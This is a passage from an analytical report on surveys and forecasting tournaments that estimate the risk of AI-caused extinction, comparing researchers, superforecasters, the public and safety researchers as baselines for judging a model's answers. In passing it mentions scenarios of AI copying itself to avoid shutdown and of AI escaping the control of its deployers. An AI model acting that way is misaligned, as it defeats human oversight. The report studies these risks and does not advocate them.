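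If researchers do respond like the public, their 5% might stand for a far smaller probability. AI Impacts gives several reasons to doubt this. Someone who means 0.0001% but feels obliged to enter a whole number would naturally enter 0% or 1%, and it is hard to see why they would enter 5%. If people who answered 5% really meant less than 1%, then perhaps those who answered 10% meant less than 2%, and it becomes unclear what those who answered 50% meant. Grace accepts that many answers of 0% and 1% might stand for tiny fractions, but correcting them would leave the median unchanged and barely change the mean.

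These are good arguments against the idea that researchers have a tiny number in mind and round it up. They don't fully address the worry that many have no number in mind and construct one from the scale in front of them. Such a person could easily write 5% to mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out".

AI Impacts also points out that respondents who had thought more about AI risk did not give lower probabilities. If the high figures came from unfamiliarity with rare events, thinking about the subject should have lowered them. This is some evidence against that explanation, but people who already find AI dangerous are more likely to think about it, which could hide a tendency for reflection to lower estimates.

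The "1 in X" format also has problems. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), a review of how to present numbers to the public, warns that readers may take a larger X for a larger risk, so that 1 in 700 seems more likely than 1 in 500. Anyone who made this mistake in the extinction survey would have lowered their estimate while trying to raise it. The answers also imply more confidence than anyone's understanding of AI's future could justify. Someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 1 in 30 million should be able to make 30 million equally confident claims and expect to be wrong about once.

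For researchers, the percentage format deserves more trust, mainly because the whole distribution of their answers is hard to explain as misreported tiny probabilities. This preference is weak, since AI Impacts knew of only one observation of the effect and nobody had tested it on researchers. For the public, neither format seems to measure a settled belief. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Harris 2024, *#200*) that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains", and that the tournament's figures could be too high or too low.

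A better question might ask for a frequency with a fixed denominator, such as the number of cases out of 100,000. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* suggests that frequencies may work better than percentages for probabilities below 1%, where percentages need decimals. A fixed denominator would also avoid the confusion over the size of X in the "1 in X" format. But this advice is about how people read probabilities and may not apply to how they produce them.

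### Concern without a prompt

All these questions name the catastrophe and ask for a number. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) instead asked researchers an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4% of the answers mentioned existential risk, meaning a catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI.

The team at University College London (UCL) used an online archive of research papers to find people who had written papers on AI and related subjects from January 2020 to February 2024, and invited 99,516 of them, chosen at random. The survey ran for a month in the summer of 2024, and participants were unpaid. Of the 4,260 people in the final analysis, 3,718 answered the open question. A researcher sorted their answers by hand into about fifty categories, assigning each answer up to three.

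AI Impacts puts the UCL survey's response rate at 4%, which matches the 4,260 responses in the analysis, while O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, which counts all 7,595 people who started the survey. About 5% of those invited finished it. The closest figure for the ESPAI is the 14% who reached the last question, so AI Impacts's criticism of the response rate is fair whichever count one uses. The 2026 paper describes the UCL team's choice of population in some detail, though AI Impacts also complains that this choice was not transparent.

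Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6%, followed by misuse at 9.9%, misinformation at 8.8% and jobs at 7.1%. But the figure for existential risk depends on what that category includes. The team counted "alignment and control" separately, at 4.0%, along with "advanced AI" at 2.0% and "disempowerment" at 1.0%. One answer under "disempowerment" was about humans losing power as AI systems become more capable, which is close to part of what the ESPAI's questions describe. Adding these three categories to existential risk gives at most 10.4%, about the same as malicious use, or less if some answers fell into several of them. Even that total relies on a generous definition, since a worry about superintelligence or control need not be a worry about extinction.

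In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam explains that she was the main coder and relied on subjective judgment to form the categories. She also writes that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling or aligning future AI. She still concludes that such fears are a small part of what concerns researchers, and the data support this conclusion, since about nine in ten answers were about something else even when the larger group is included.

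The UCL survey measures what researchers think of first when they can name only one thing, whereas the ESPAI's extinction questions measure how likely they consider an outcome that someone else has named. The UCL result therefore doesn't refute the ESPAI or show that only 3% of researchers take extinction seriously. A researcher can put the chance of an extinction-level outcome at 5% and still worry most about misinformation, which she may regard as certain and already under way. The ESPAI found something similar when its organisers asked how much concern eleven possible scenarios deserved. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with the wrong goals ranked seventh, behind false information, inequality and several others.

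A model could therefore match one survey and differ from the other. Suppose it answers 5% whenever someone asks for the probability of an extinction-level outcome, but brings up extinction in a third of its replies to an open question about what is most worrying. Its probability estimate would match the typical researcher's, but it would mention extinction about ten times as often as researchers did. People who complain that a chatbot is alarmist may well have noticed how often it brings up extinction, which asking it for probabilities wouldn't reveal.

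### Whether the questions presuppose the danger

O'Donovan and colleagues think the ESPAI's framing undermines the value of its findings. In their view, its questions treat AI researchers as having privileged knowledge of the future, hide the diversity of their opinions, and exclude other ways of thinking about risk. They also note that an organisation focused on existential risk ran the survey.

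The complaint about diversity seems mistaken, since the ESPAI's published results show very wide disagreement and its organisers asked about nine scenarios besides the two that involve AI systems with the wrong goals. The complaint about other ways of thinking is stronger, because a researcher who considers the probability of extinction meaningless can skip the question or write down a number, and neither response records that opinion.

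Thomas Dietterich declined to take the survey, and his objection was partly to its wording as well. He told Scientific American that it focused on how much people should worry, when it would be more useful to analyse each risk carefully and decide on policies to reduce it. He doubted that most respondents were doing such analysis, and the survey didn't require them to back up their predictions. He also thought almost any result could support alarming conclusions when the questions assume high-level machine intelligence will exist. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but later regretted it because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

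AI Impacts replies that the survey is less focused on extinction than its critics think. Half of the respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before seeing any mention of extinction, even as an example, and the direct question about it came at the end. The organisers had also tested the questions on people who said aloud what they thought each one meant. Grace told Scientific American that surveys should cover other concerns too, but that at least one should establish whether researchers consider extinction a real risk.

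The general question may push answers up merely by making respondents consider an outcome that few would have raised themselves. It doesn't presuppose danger, because they can answer 0%. The ESPAI's experiments can't measure this effect, because every version named the outcome. Researchers could measure it by asking a random half of respondents to list the ways AI might affect humanity in the long run, with a probability for each, before they see the word "extinction".

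The loss-of-control version of the question comes closer to naming a mechanism than the general version does, and it had the higher median. This is awkward for anyone who uses Van Erven's objection to argue that the survey exaggerates the risk. More specific wording might improve the question, but on this evidence it would not make the answers less alarming.

### A prediction about votes reported as a probability

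Sometimes a survey question is clear enough, but the report describes a different question. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute has repeatedly surveyed experts, superforecasters and the public since 2025 through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel's first report stated that "the average expert thinks there is a 23% chance" of rapid AI progress by 2030. The institute had instead described slow, moderate and rapid progress and asked what percentage of panellists would choose each, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened.

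A share of votes and a probability can differ widely. Someone who is certain that a referendum will pass with 52% of the vote should answer 52% if asked for the vote share and 100% if asked for the chance that it passes. titotal's *explaining a subtle but important error in the leap survey* shows how the same problem affects the panel's forecasts. Suppose, using numbers similar to titotal's, that an expert sees a 23% chance of rapid progress. She expects 90% of panellists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. The average share she should expect is 0.23 × 90 + 0.77 × 20, or about 36%.

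Her best answer also depends on how the institute scores it. The institute used squared error, which rewards predicting the average, so she should say 36%. If it had used absolute error, which rewards predicting the median, she should say 20%, because that share is much more likely than the other possible result. Under either rule, her answer is a prediction of the share, not her probability of rapid progress.

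Few panellists are likely to have done this calculation. The question ran to three and a half pages, most of which described the scenarios, and one superforecaster admitted that he had misread it. Some panellists probably made predictions about votes, while others probably estimated the chance of rapid progress because they thought that was the question. This makes it hard to say what the 23% average measures.

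After Yarrow Bouchard noticed the problem and titotal raised it with the institute, its staff corrected the report to say that the average expert "thinks that 23% of LEAP panelists will say" that progress most closely matches the rapid scenario. This fixes the description, but it can't show what the respondents meant.

The institute asked about votes so that it could score the forecasts. In 2030 people may still disagree about whether progress was rapid, but anyone will be able to count the panel's votes. Karger also argued that separating a stubborn person's own view from what he expects his colleagues to conclude is useful. titotal accepts that some questions should be scoreable, but replies that one answer can't reveal both an expert's own view and his expectations of the panel. An expert who predicts a 50% share might think rapid progress has an even chance and expect the panel to recognise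 it, or might think the panel will choose at random. The obvious remedy is to ask for the probability of rapid progress directly and add a separate, scoreable question about the panel. Karger also said that the error had no large effect on the report's main findings, and titotal agrees that it doesn't invalidate the rest of the survey.

A later question avoided the confusion between shares and probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in the spring of 2026, panellists gave the probability that more than half of the panel would agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists. The median expert said 80%. The institute can score this probability, although it is about the panel's verdict.

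### Matching the words

A baseline is therefore specific to both a group of people and a question wording. When machine-learning researchers were asked about extinction-level outcomes, their median answer was 5% for one question and 10% for another, and the mean depended heavily on whether they had to give probabilities to other outcomes at the same time. A fair test gives the model the same wording that people saw, including any definitions, assumptions and examples, and asks for an answer in the same units. Ideally it also includes the preceding questions, since the gap between answers about tasks and answers about occupations suggests that earlier questions can affect later answers.

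Asking the model and the researchers the same question is necessary but not enough. Suppose a model answers 10% to all three direct versions of the extinction question. The researchers' median was 5% on the general and 100-year versions and 10% on the loss-of-control version. Someone who reports only the general version will say that the model overstates the risk, while someone who reports only the loss-of-control version will say that it agrees with the experts. Both comparisons are accurate, but they differ because the researchers' median was higher for the loss-of-control wording, which should, if anything, have lowered their answers.

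Among these researchers, rewording the question can move the median by five percentage points and the mean by about seven. A gap smaller than this framing effect is not evidence that a model estimates the risk differently from the researchers. For example, an answer of 7% where the median is 5% is not evidence of overstatement, but a model that answers 40% to every version is above the researchers on every wording the survey used. For gaps between these extremes, a tester should give the model several versions of the question and check whether its answers are consistently above or consistently below the researchers' answers.

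The size of the framing effect depends on the group and the question, so the margin for researchers can't be applied to everyone. An answer of 0.01% for extinction from any cause is 500 times lower than the college graduates' median in one format and 1,500 times higher than their median in the other. No sensible margin could cover a gap that large, so it would be better not to use those medians as a baseline.

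## Forecasting tournaments and superforecasters

The college graduates whose estimates fell by a factor of 600,000 when the answer format changed had little practice putting numbers on unlikely events. Superforecasters have much more practice with probabilities. The name comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in a US intelligence agency's forecasting contest from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for events such as elections, wars and exchange rate changes, mostly less than a year ahead. The project scored the forecasts against the outcomes and each year named roughly the most accurate 2% of volunteers superforecasters. Most of them ranked highly again the next year, which luck alone would not explain.

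Choosing superforecasters for their forecasting record has an advantage over the alternatives, because it doesn't select for people who work on AI or worry about it. The scoring also rewards useful habits, such as looking for similar past cases and changing an estimate when new evidence arrives. An AI catastrophe would depend on how governments and companies react, which is closer to what superforecasters have practised predicting than to what most computer scientists study.

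### The tournament of 2022

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or existential risk in general answered the same questions from June to October 2022. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and then in mixed teams. In the fourth stage, they read another team's arguments and could revise their forecasts again.

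The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes bonuses for participants who wrote persuasive rationales and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts. The organisers could measure these sooner than the accuracy of forecasts about 2100.

The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. The median AI expert said 3%, about eight times as much. Both figures exclude futures in which people survive but are disempowered, so they can't be compared directly with the ESPAI's 5%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, the superforecasters' median was 2.13%, between five and six times their figure for extinction. Some forecasters argued that an AI would have little reason to make the effort to kill people in remote places. Asking superforecasters about this lesser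 catastrophe instead of extinction therefore raises the estimate nearly as much as asking AI experts about extinction instead of superforecasters.

Chance in recruitment probably doesn't explain the eightfold gap. A reader pointed out in the discussion below the institute's announcement that, for extinction from any cause, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval was about twice the lower end for superforecasters and about three times for most of the experts. The interval shows how much the median might have changed if the institute had recruited other people of the same kind, not how unsure the forecasters were. It would have had zero width if everyone had answered 0.4%, even if they had all admitted to guessing.

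The makeup of the expert group is a bigger concern. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which many people worry about extinction from AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts (51%) dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters, and those who stayed had chosen to spend months debating human extinction. The background material on AI risk may also have influenced them, since four of the seven earlier estimates it listed were 5%. The 3% therefore comes from a rather unusual set of experts, and it would be a mistake to treat it as a second measurement of the profession that the ESPAI surveyed.

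The superforecasters' answers also have problems. One participant wrote afterwards that he believed the organisers had counted him as a superforecaster although he wasn't one. Another remembered people giving an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, which can't be right. These are anecdotes, and a fair number of careless answers can leave a median almost unchanged, but they are a reason not to trust the second decimal place of 0.38%.

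Superforecasters gave AI risk a low probability, but they did not dismiss it. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among risks to humanity, superforecasters gave AI the largest share. A language model that described them as unconcerned about AI would be misreporting their views.

### Why the argument did not close the gap

Four months of discussion changed few minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, point out that this would be puzzling if both sides had weighed the evidence as probability theory prescribes. They find it less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when a wrong forecast won't embarrass them for decades. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run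 but not the short run, and overestimated how high other people's long-run forecasts would be.

The pattern in the forecasts is weak evidence of bias, because someone who thinks the danger will come from AI far more capable than today's should expect little unusual within two years and a great deal by 2100. The overestimation of other people's forecasts is harder to explain that way. Participants also offered more ordinary explanations, such as that discussion took place in comment threads, replies could take more than a week, and the organisers encouraged people to spread their attention over dozens of questions. One superforecaster recalled that many of his colleagues suspected recent AI progress was the same hype that had led to earlier disappointments, and that he never got them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed.

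The institute then tried a smaller, more intensive version. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics, and had them work together for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in effective altruism. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

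The participants forecast the probability of an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, which meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or world output below $1 trillion a year. This is broader than extinction but narrower than an extinction-level outcome, because billions of people living under permanent AI rule with a working economy would not count. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Little of this small convergence was due to the project. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed the change to the new attention to AI risk from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4.

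Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to have caused the disagreement. The participants therefore searched for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer should, on average over both possible results, narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%.

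Their example of a fairly informative question shows why the effect is so small. A concerned participant at 25% sees a one-in-five chance of a reassuring result, which would lower her estimate to 6.2%. Otherwise, it rises to 29.7%. A sceptic at 1% sees a one-in-five chance of an alarming result, which would raise his estimate to 3.37%. Otherwise, it falls to 0.41%. Even if she got the reassuring result and he got the alarming one, she would still be more worried than he would. The two would already disagree less if a single observation could be expected to bring them together.

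The two groups gave similar answers to some long-run questions but disagreed about timing. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed humans at more than 95% of economically relevant thinking tasks by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. Sceptics put a 30% chance on AI causing at least one of a set of very bad outcomes in the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and very low well-being, while the concerned group put it at 40%. But the median sceptic expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, and the median concerned participant expected this in 2045.

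The two groups' dates reflected different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, humans, had often wiped out less intelligent ones. Forecasting records don't test starting points like these. The disagreement matters for choosing a baseline because evidence that arrives before 2030 probably won't eliminate the difference between 20% and 0.12%.

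### How the forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance, so the overall record doesn't show that either group forecasts better. Educated members of the public did much worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

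On AI, both groups had expected much slower progress than occurred. The table gives the probabilities they had assigned to what then happened.

| What happened | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
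| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts did better on all four. If the events were independent, we could multiply the ratios between the two columns, and the results would favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on language models improving faster than people had expected, so together they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. Each result alone favours the experts by between two and four to one, which is reasonable evidence that they understood AI progress better, but not much more than that.

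Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air, the experts by nearly twice as much. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, so they were less wrong about AI but more wrong about climate technology.

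A survey at the end of the XPT partly shows how faster AI progress would have changed the superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk. It asked for the risk on the assumption that AI as capable as humans, or an equally transformative AI, arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median on that survey was 0.225% without this assumption and 1% with it. So by their own account, learning that they had greatly underestimated the pace of AI progress would more than quadruple their estimate but still leave it at a third of the experts' 3%. Most of the disagreement was about what happens after such AI exists, which no benchmark result has tested.

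People who are very worried about AI can also have good short-range records. Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, helped check the forecasts for 2025 that 421 people had made in a survey by the educational website AI Digest. The respondents were mostly junior people with some experience in AI. Three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every job would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction, and half expected such machines by 2030.

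Their median forecasts of benchmark scores were mostly close. They expected a best score of 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the result was 40.7%. Their forecasts were somewhat too high on one programming test (88% forecast, 80.9% actual) and much too low on a test of hacking skills (62%, 82%). They were less accurate outside the benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but it was $30.4 billion. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from biological and similar weapons to "high", and it did. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

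This comparison can't settle who forecasts AI better, because the AI Digest's respondents were forecasting one year ahead from the end of 2024, while the XPT's had stopped updating their forecasts a month before ChatGPT appeared. But within the AI Digest's sample, respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as the others, which counts against the idea that people worry about AI because they believe any hype about it.

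In a longer comparison, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored several groups' forecasts against eighteen months of progress and also found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still expected too little. However, Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the scenario *AI 2027* overestimated progress, implying that AI would by now manage tasks more than a hundred times as long as those it completes reliably in OpenAI's and Google's own work. The superforecasters' underestimates therefore don't show that the boldest forecasts were right.

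### Does accuracy carry over to catastrophe?

Before the XPT, Karger and colleagues warned that forecasting tournaments suit existential risk badly, because feedback on accuracy is slow and short-run events that stand in for long-run ones are hard to find. The tournament's results strengthen this warning. Participants' short-range accuracy was almost unrelated to their views on long-run risk, so selecting the most accurate participants doesn't produce a different estimate of extinction risk.

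Good short-range scores may partly reflect a habit of expecting little change, rather than skill relevant to forecasting catastrophe. The typical individual in the XPT, superforecaster or expert, failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change. The rule did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that move slowly. The same rule would put the chance of human extinction at zero every year and be right until extinction happened, so its good scores don't make it a reliable guide to that risk. A forecaster who tends to expect little change will score well for the same reason and also give low probabilities of catastrophe, so we can't tell from his record whether those low probabilities come from insight or from habit.

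A superforecaster's track record is still some useful evidence. It shows that the person can handle probabilities, notice when a question requires less than it seems to, and avoid being carried away by a good story. These abilities should help with any forecast, and it is hard to see why people who lack them would do better on extinction just because the subject is harder.

A forecast of AI catastrophe needs several kinds of knowledge, and people who are good at one may be poor at another. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that people with impressive records on AI built them on technical questions, where extending a straight line on a graph worked well. The technical predictions in Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021) mostly held up, but most of the political and cultural ones didn't. The AI Digest's respondents likewise predicted benchmarks well but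 overestimated public concern. Someone who is right about how fast AI improves can therefore be wrong about whether governments would react in time, which could make their estimate of the risk too high or too low.

Another way to identify the better judges in the XPT is to see who best predicted other participants' forecasts. Those people gave lower probabilities for every risk, and the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure gave a median probability of 0.088% for extinction from AI. But people who think like most members of a group can predict its answers more easily. In a tournament where the very worried were a minority, this measure would favour low estimates whether or not they were correct.

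### The panel in 2026

The XPT's figures are now four years old, and superforecasters' expectations about AI have changed considerably since. The best current evidence comes from LEAP, the institute's repeated survey. Its panel includes AI scientists, people from industry, economists, policy researchers, about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The institute weights the public's answers to match the US population.

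In the panel's eighth wave, in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about how important AI will be by 2040. Answers were on a ten-point scale on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06 and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much as the experts', which roughly halved the gap between the two groups.

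On some questions about speed, the superforecasters had come to expect faster progress than the experts. The median superforecaster expected AI to reach an 80% success rate in 2028 on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours, compared with 2030 for the median expert and 2037 for the public. The superforecasters and the experts both gave a median chance of 80% that most of the panel would recognise artificial general intelligence before 2100. If that happens, the median superforecaster expected it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. When the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century is included, the date by which the experts saw an even chance falls somewhere between 2050 and 2065.

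Even these forecasts may have underestimated the pace of AI progress. All three groups predicted that by the end of 2026, the longest tasks AI could complete with 80% success would take a human between three and four hours. That length was an hour and a half when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR had measured three hours and six minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

Although superforecasters expect faster progress and much more powerful AI, almost 70% of them thought AI's effect on the United States over the next twenty years would be positive, compared with 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public. A model that described AI's overall effects as positively as the typical superforecaster does would sound too optimistic to most Americans.

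The ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, included direct questions about catastrophe. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, respondents estimated the probability that over a tenth of humanity would die within five years from any cause, and the probability that this many would die because of AI. They gave both estimates for a "slow" scenario, in which AI by 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, and a "rapid" one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The institute's written summary gives the experts' median answers.

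| Median expert's probability of a catastrophe from AI | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

If AI progress was rapid, the experts' median probability of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 was 15%, and the median expert attributed about two thirds of the risk to AI. If progress was slow, the share attributed to AI was roughly 30%. Some respondents thought a large catastrophe without AI involvement had become hard to imagine, while others considered war or disease serious dangers in their own right. They also disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before deaths reached 10% of humanity.

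The experts' 10% is the probability that humanity loses a tenth of its people if progress is rapid, whereas language models tend to give 10% for extinction-level outcomes. Humanity could recover from the loss the experts were forecasting, and their figure excludes permanent disempowerment without mass death. Their overall figure would lie between 2% and 10%, depending on how likely rapid progress is. LEAP's 23% for rapid progress can't be used for that probability because it was a forecast of panellists' votes.

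All three groups also estimated the chance of a much smaller harm, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster said 70%, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%. The superforecasters were the most worried group here, so the low extinction figures they gave in 2022 don't reflect a general view that AI is safe. Nor does the public's higher extinction figure, given when asked for a percentage, reflect a general view that AI is dangerous. A model could overstate the chance of extinction and understate the chance of a serious accident, both relative to the superforecasters' estimates.

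### When AI systems forecast as well as people

The case for using superforecasters to correct models depends on superforecasters being better at forecasting. On short-range questions, they were until recently. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals led by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, but by the summer of 2026 their lead had shrunk to 0.26 points, which is far too small to distinguish from luck.

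Individual humans still held the top four places when Wilson ranked people and AI systems together, so the best people keep some advantage. But *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places in August in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to both. AFP reported that they held the top two when the contest ended in September. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in July, though the Institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to extrapolate from them.

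If a good short-range record makes superforecasters authorities on extinction risk, it should do the same for these systems, and a tester could no longer say that a model is wrong because people with better records disagree with it. If such a record confers little authority, as the XPT's results suggest, a tester can't use the superforecasters' 0.38% to correct a model either. In both cases, the figure can still serve as a baseline showing what one careful group believed in 2022.

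However, the systems that win contests differ from the chatbots most people use. They search for news, break a question into parts and combine several models' answers. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that ordinary models are about six months behind them. He also describes two weaknesses relevant to forecasting AI risk. First, when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else happens first. A forecast of AI catastrophe contains many of these. Second, the best forecasters, both human and AI, keep underestimating AI. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics, within the year, but AI solved one in that time.

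Agreement between a model and human forecasters would also be less reassuring than it looks, because models are trained on text that includes the published results of the ESPAI and the XPT. A model that answers 3% may only be repeating the AI experts' median. A more informative test would be to give the catastrophe questions from LEAP's ninth wave to ordinary chatbots and to the systems that win forecasting contests, all on the same day. If the contest-winning systems consistently gave lower probabilities, that would be weak evidence that the chatbots overstate the risk. It would remain weak as long as people's accuracy on short-range questions is unrelated to their views about extinction.

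## Safety researchers and staff of AI companies

Safety researchers have spent years studying AI risk, which gives them a more direct claim to expertise than superforecasters, who earned their reputation by forecasting other things. Safety researchers also estimate the risk to be far higher than superforecasters or machine-learning researchers do.

### What safety researchers answer

In February 2026, guests at the Summit on Existential Security estimated "the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 people who agreed to share their answers publicly, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and nine people said 70% or more. Nobody said less than 5%, which was the median among machine-learning researchers in 2023.

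The two groups answered different questions, though. The summit question had a deadline, which should lower the answers, but it didn't specify a cause, so it also covered nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Unlike the ESPAI question, it didn't require the disempowerment to be as severe as extinction. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. These differences may explain part of the fivefold gap between the medians, but probably not most of it. The rest of the summit survey was almost entirely about AI, so few respondents can have been thinking mainly of other dangers.

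The Centre for Effective Altruism's events staff organised the *Summit on Existential Security 2023* and invited people they regarded as leaders and key thinkers on AI safety and existential risk. Critics objected that the guest list favoured one circle of organisations with similar views. It under-represented some people who would probably have given higher answers, such as campaigners for a pause in AI development, and others who might have given lower ones, such as academic machine-learning researchers who work on safety. This makes the 25% less representative of the field, but it is unclear from the guest list whether the figure is too high or too low.

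Publishing only the answers of people who consented is another possible source of bias, and it could also work in either direction. Guests with very high estimates might refuse because they don't want to look like cranks, and guests with low ones because they don't want to seem dismissive of their colleagues' work. But refusals are unlikely to have created the gap between the guests' estimates and those of machine-learning researchers. Even if 30 more guests had answered and refused consent, and all had said 14% or less, the median for the whole group would still have been about 14%.

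An earlier survey also found high estimates. In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose staff are unusually pessimistic about AI, sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and several research groups, and 44 replied. He first asked how likely it was that the future would be "drastically less" valuable than it could have been because humanity did too little technical safety research. The median answer was 20%. He then asked how likely the same outcome was because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them wanted, and the median answer was 30%.

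| Survey | Answers | Outcome | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar survey, 2020 | 75 | Existential catastrophe due to AI, at any time | 10% | 23% |
| Bensinger, 2021 | 44 | Drastic loss of future value because AI systems don't do what their deployers want, at any time | 30% | 40% |
| Summit guests, 2026 | 59 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause, before 2100 | 25% | 34% |

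The gap between the 2020 and 2021 surveys is strange, because they went to overlapping groups and the 2020 question also covered deliberate misuse of AI, which should have made its answers higher. Part of the explanation is that MIRI staff made up 5 of the 27 people who gave an affiliation in 2021 but only 1 of 43 in 2020, and their mean answer to Bensinger's second question was 80%. But the median for people at the other named organisations was still 26%.

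The answer format may have mattered as well. Bensinger let people write any number, while the 2020 survey offered a list with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which makes low answers seem normal. Safety researchers still seem susceptible to framing effects, even though they have thought about these probabilities far more than most people.

Bensinger had also predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would assign a probability above 10% to an outcome like the one in his first question. Only 11 of the 19 respondents who fitted his description did. A model that describes safety researchers as united in expecting disaster would overestimate their concern even more than Bensinger, an insider, did.

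We can't tell from these surveys whether the field has become more or less worried since 2021, because the outcomes, the deadlines and the people invited to respond all changed.

### Did they choose the field because they were worried?

The usual objection to using safety researchers as a baseline is that people mostly enter the field because they already think AI is very dangerous. If so, the field would be full of worried people whether or not the danger was real. An observation supports a claim only to the extent that we would expect it more if the claim were true than if it were false, so on this selection argument, safety researchers' worry is weak evidence of danger.

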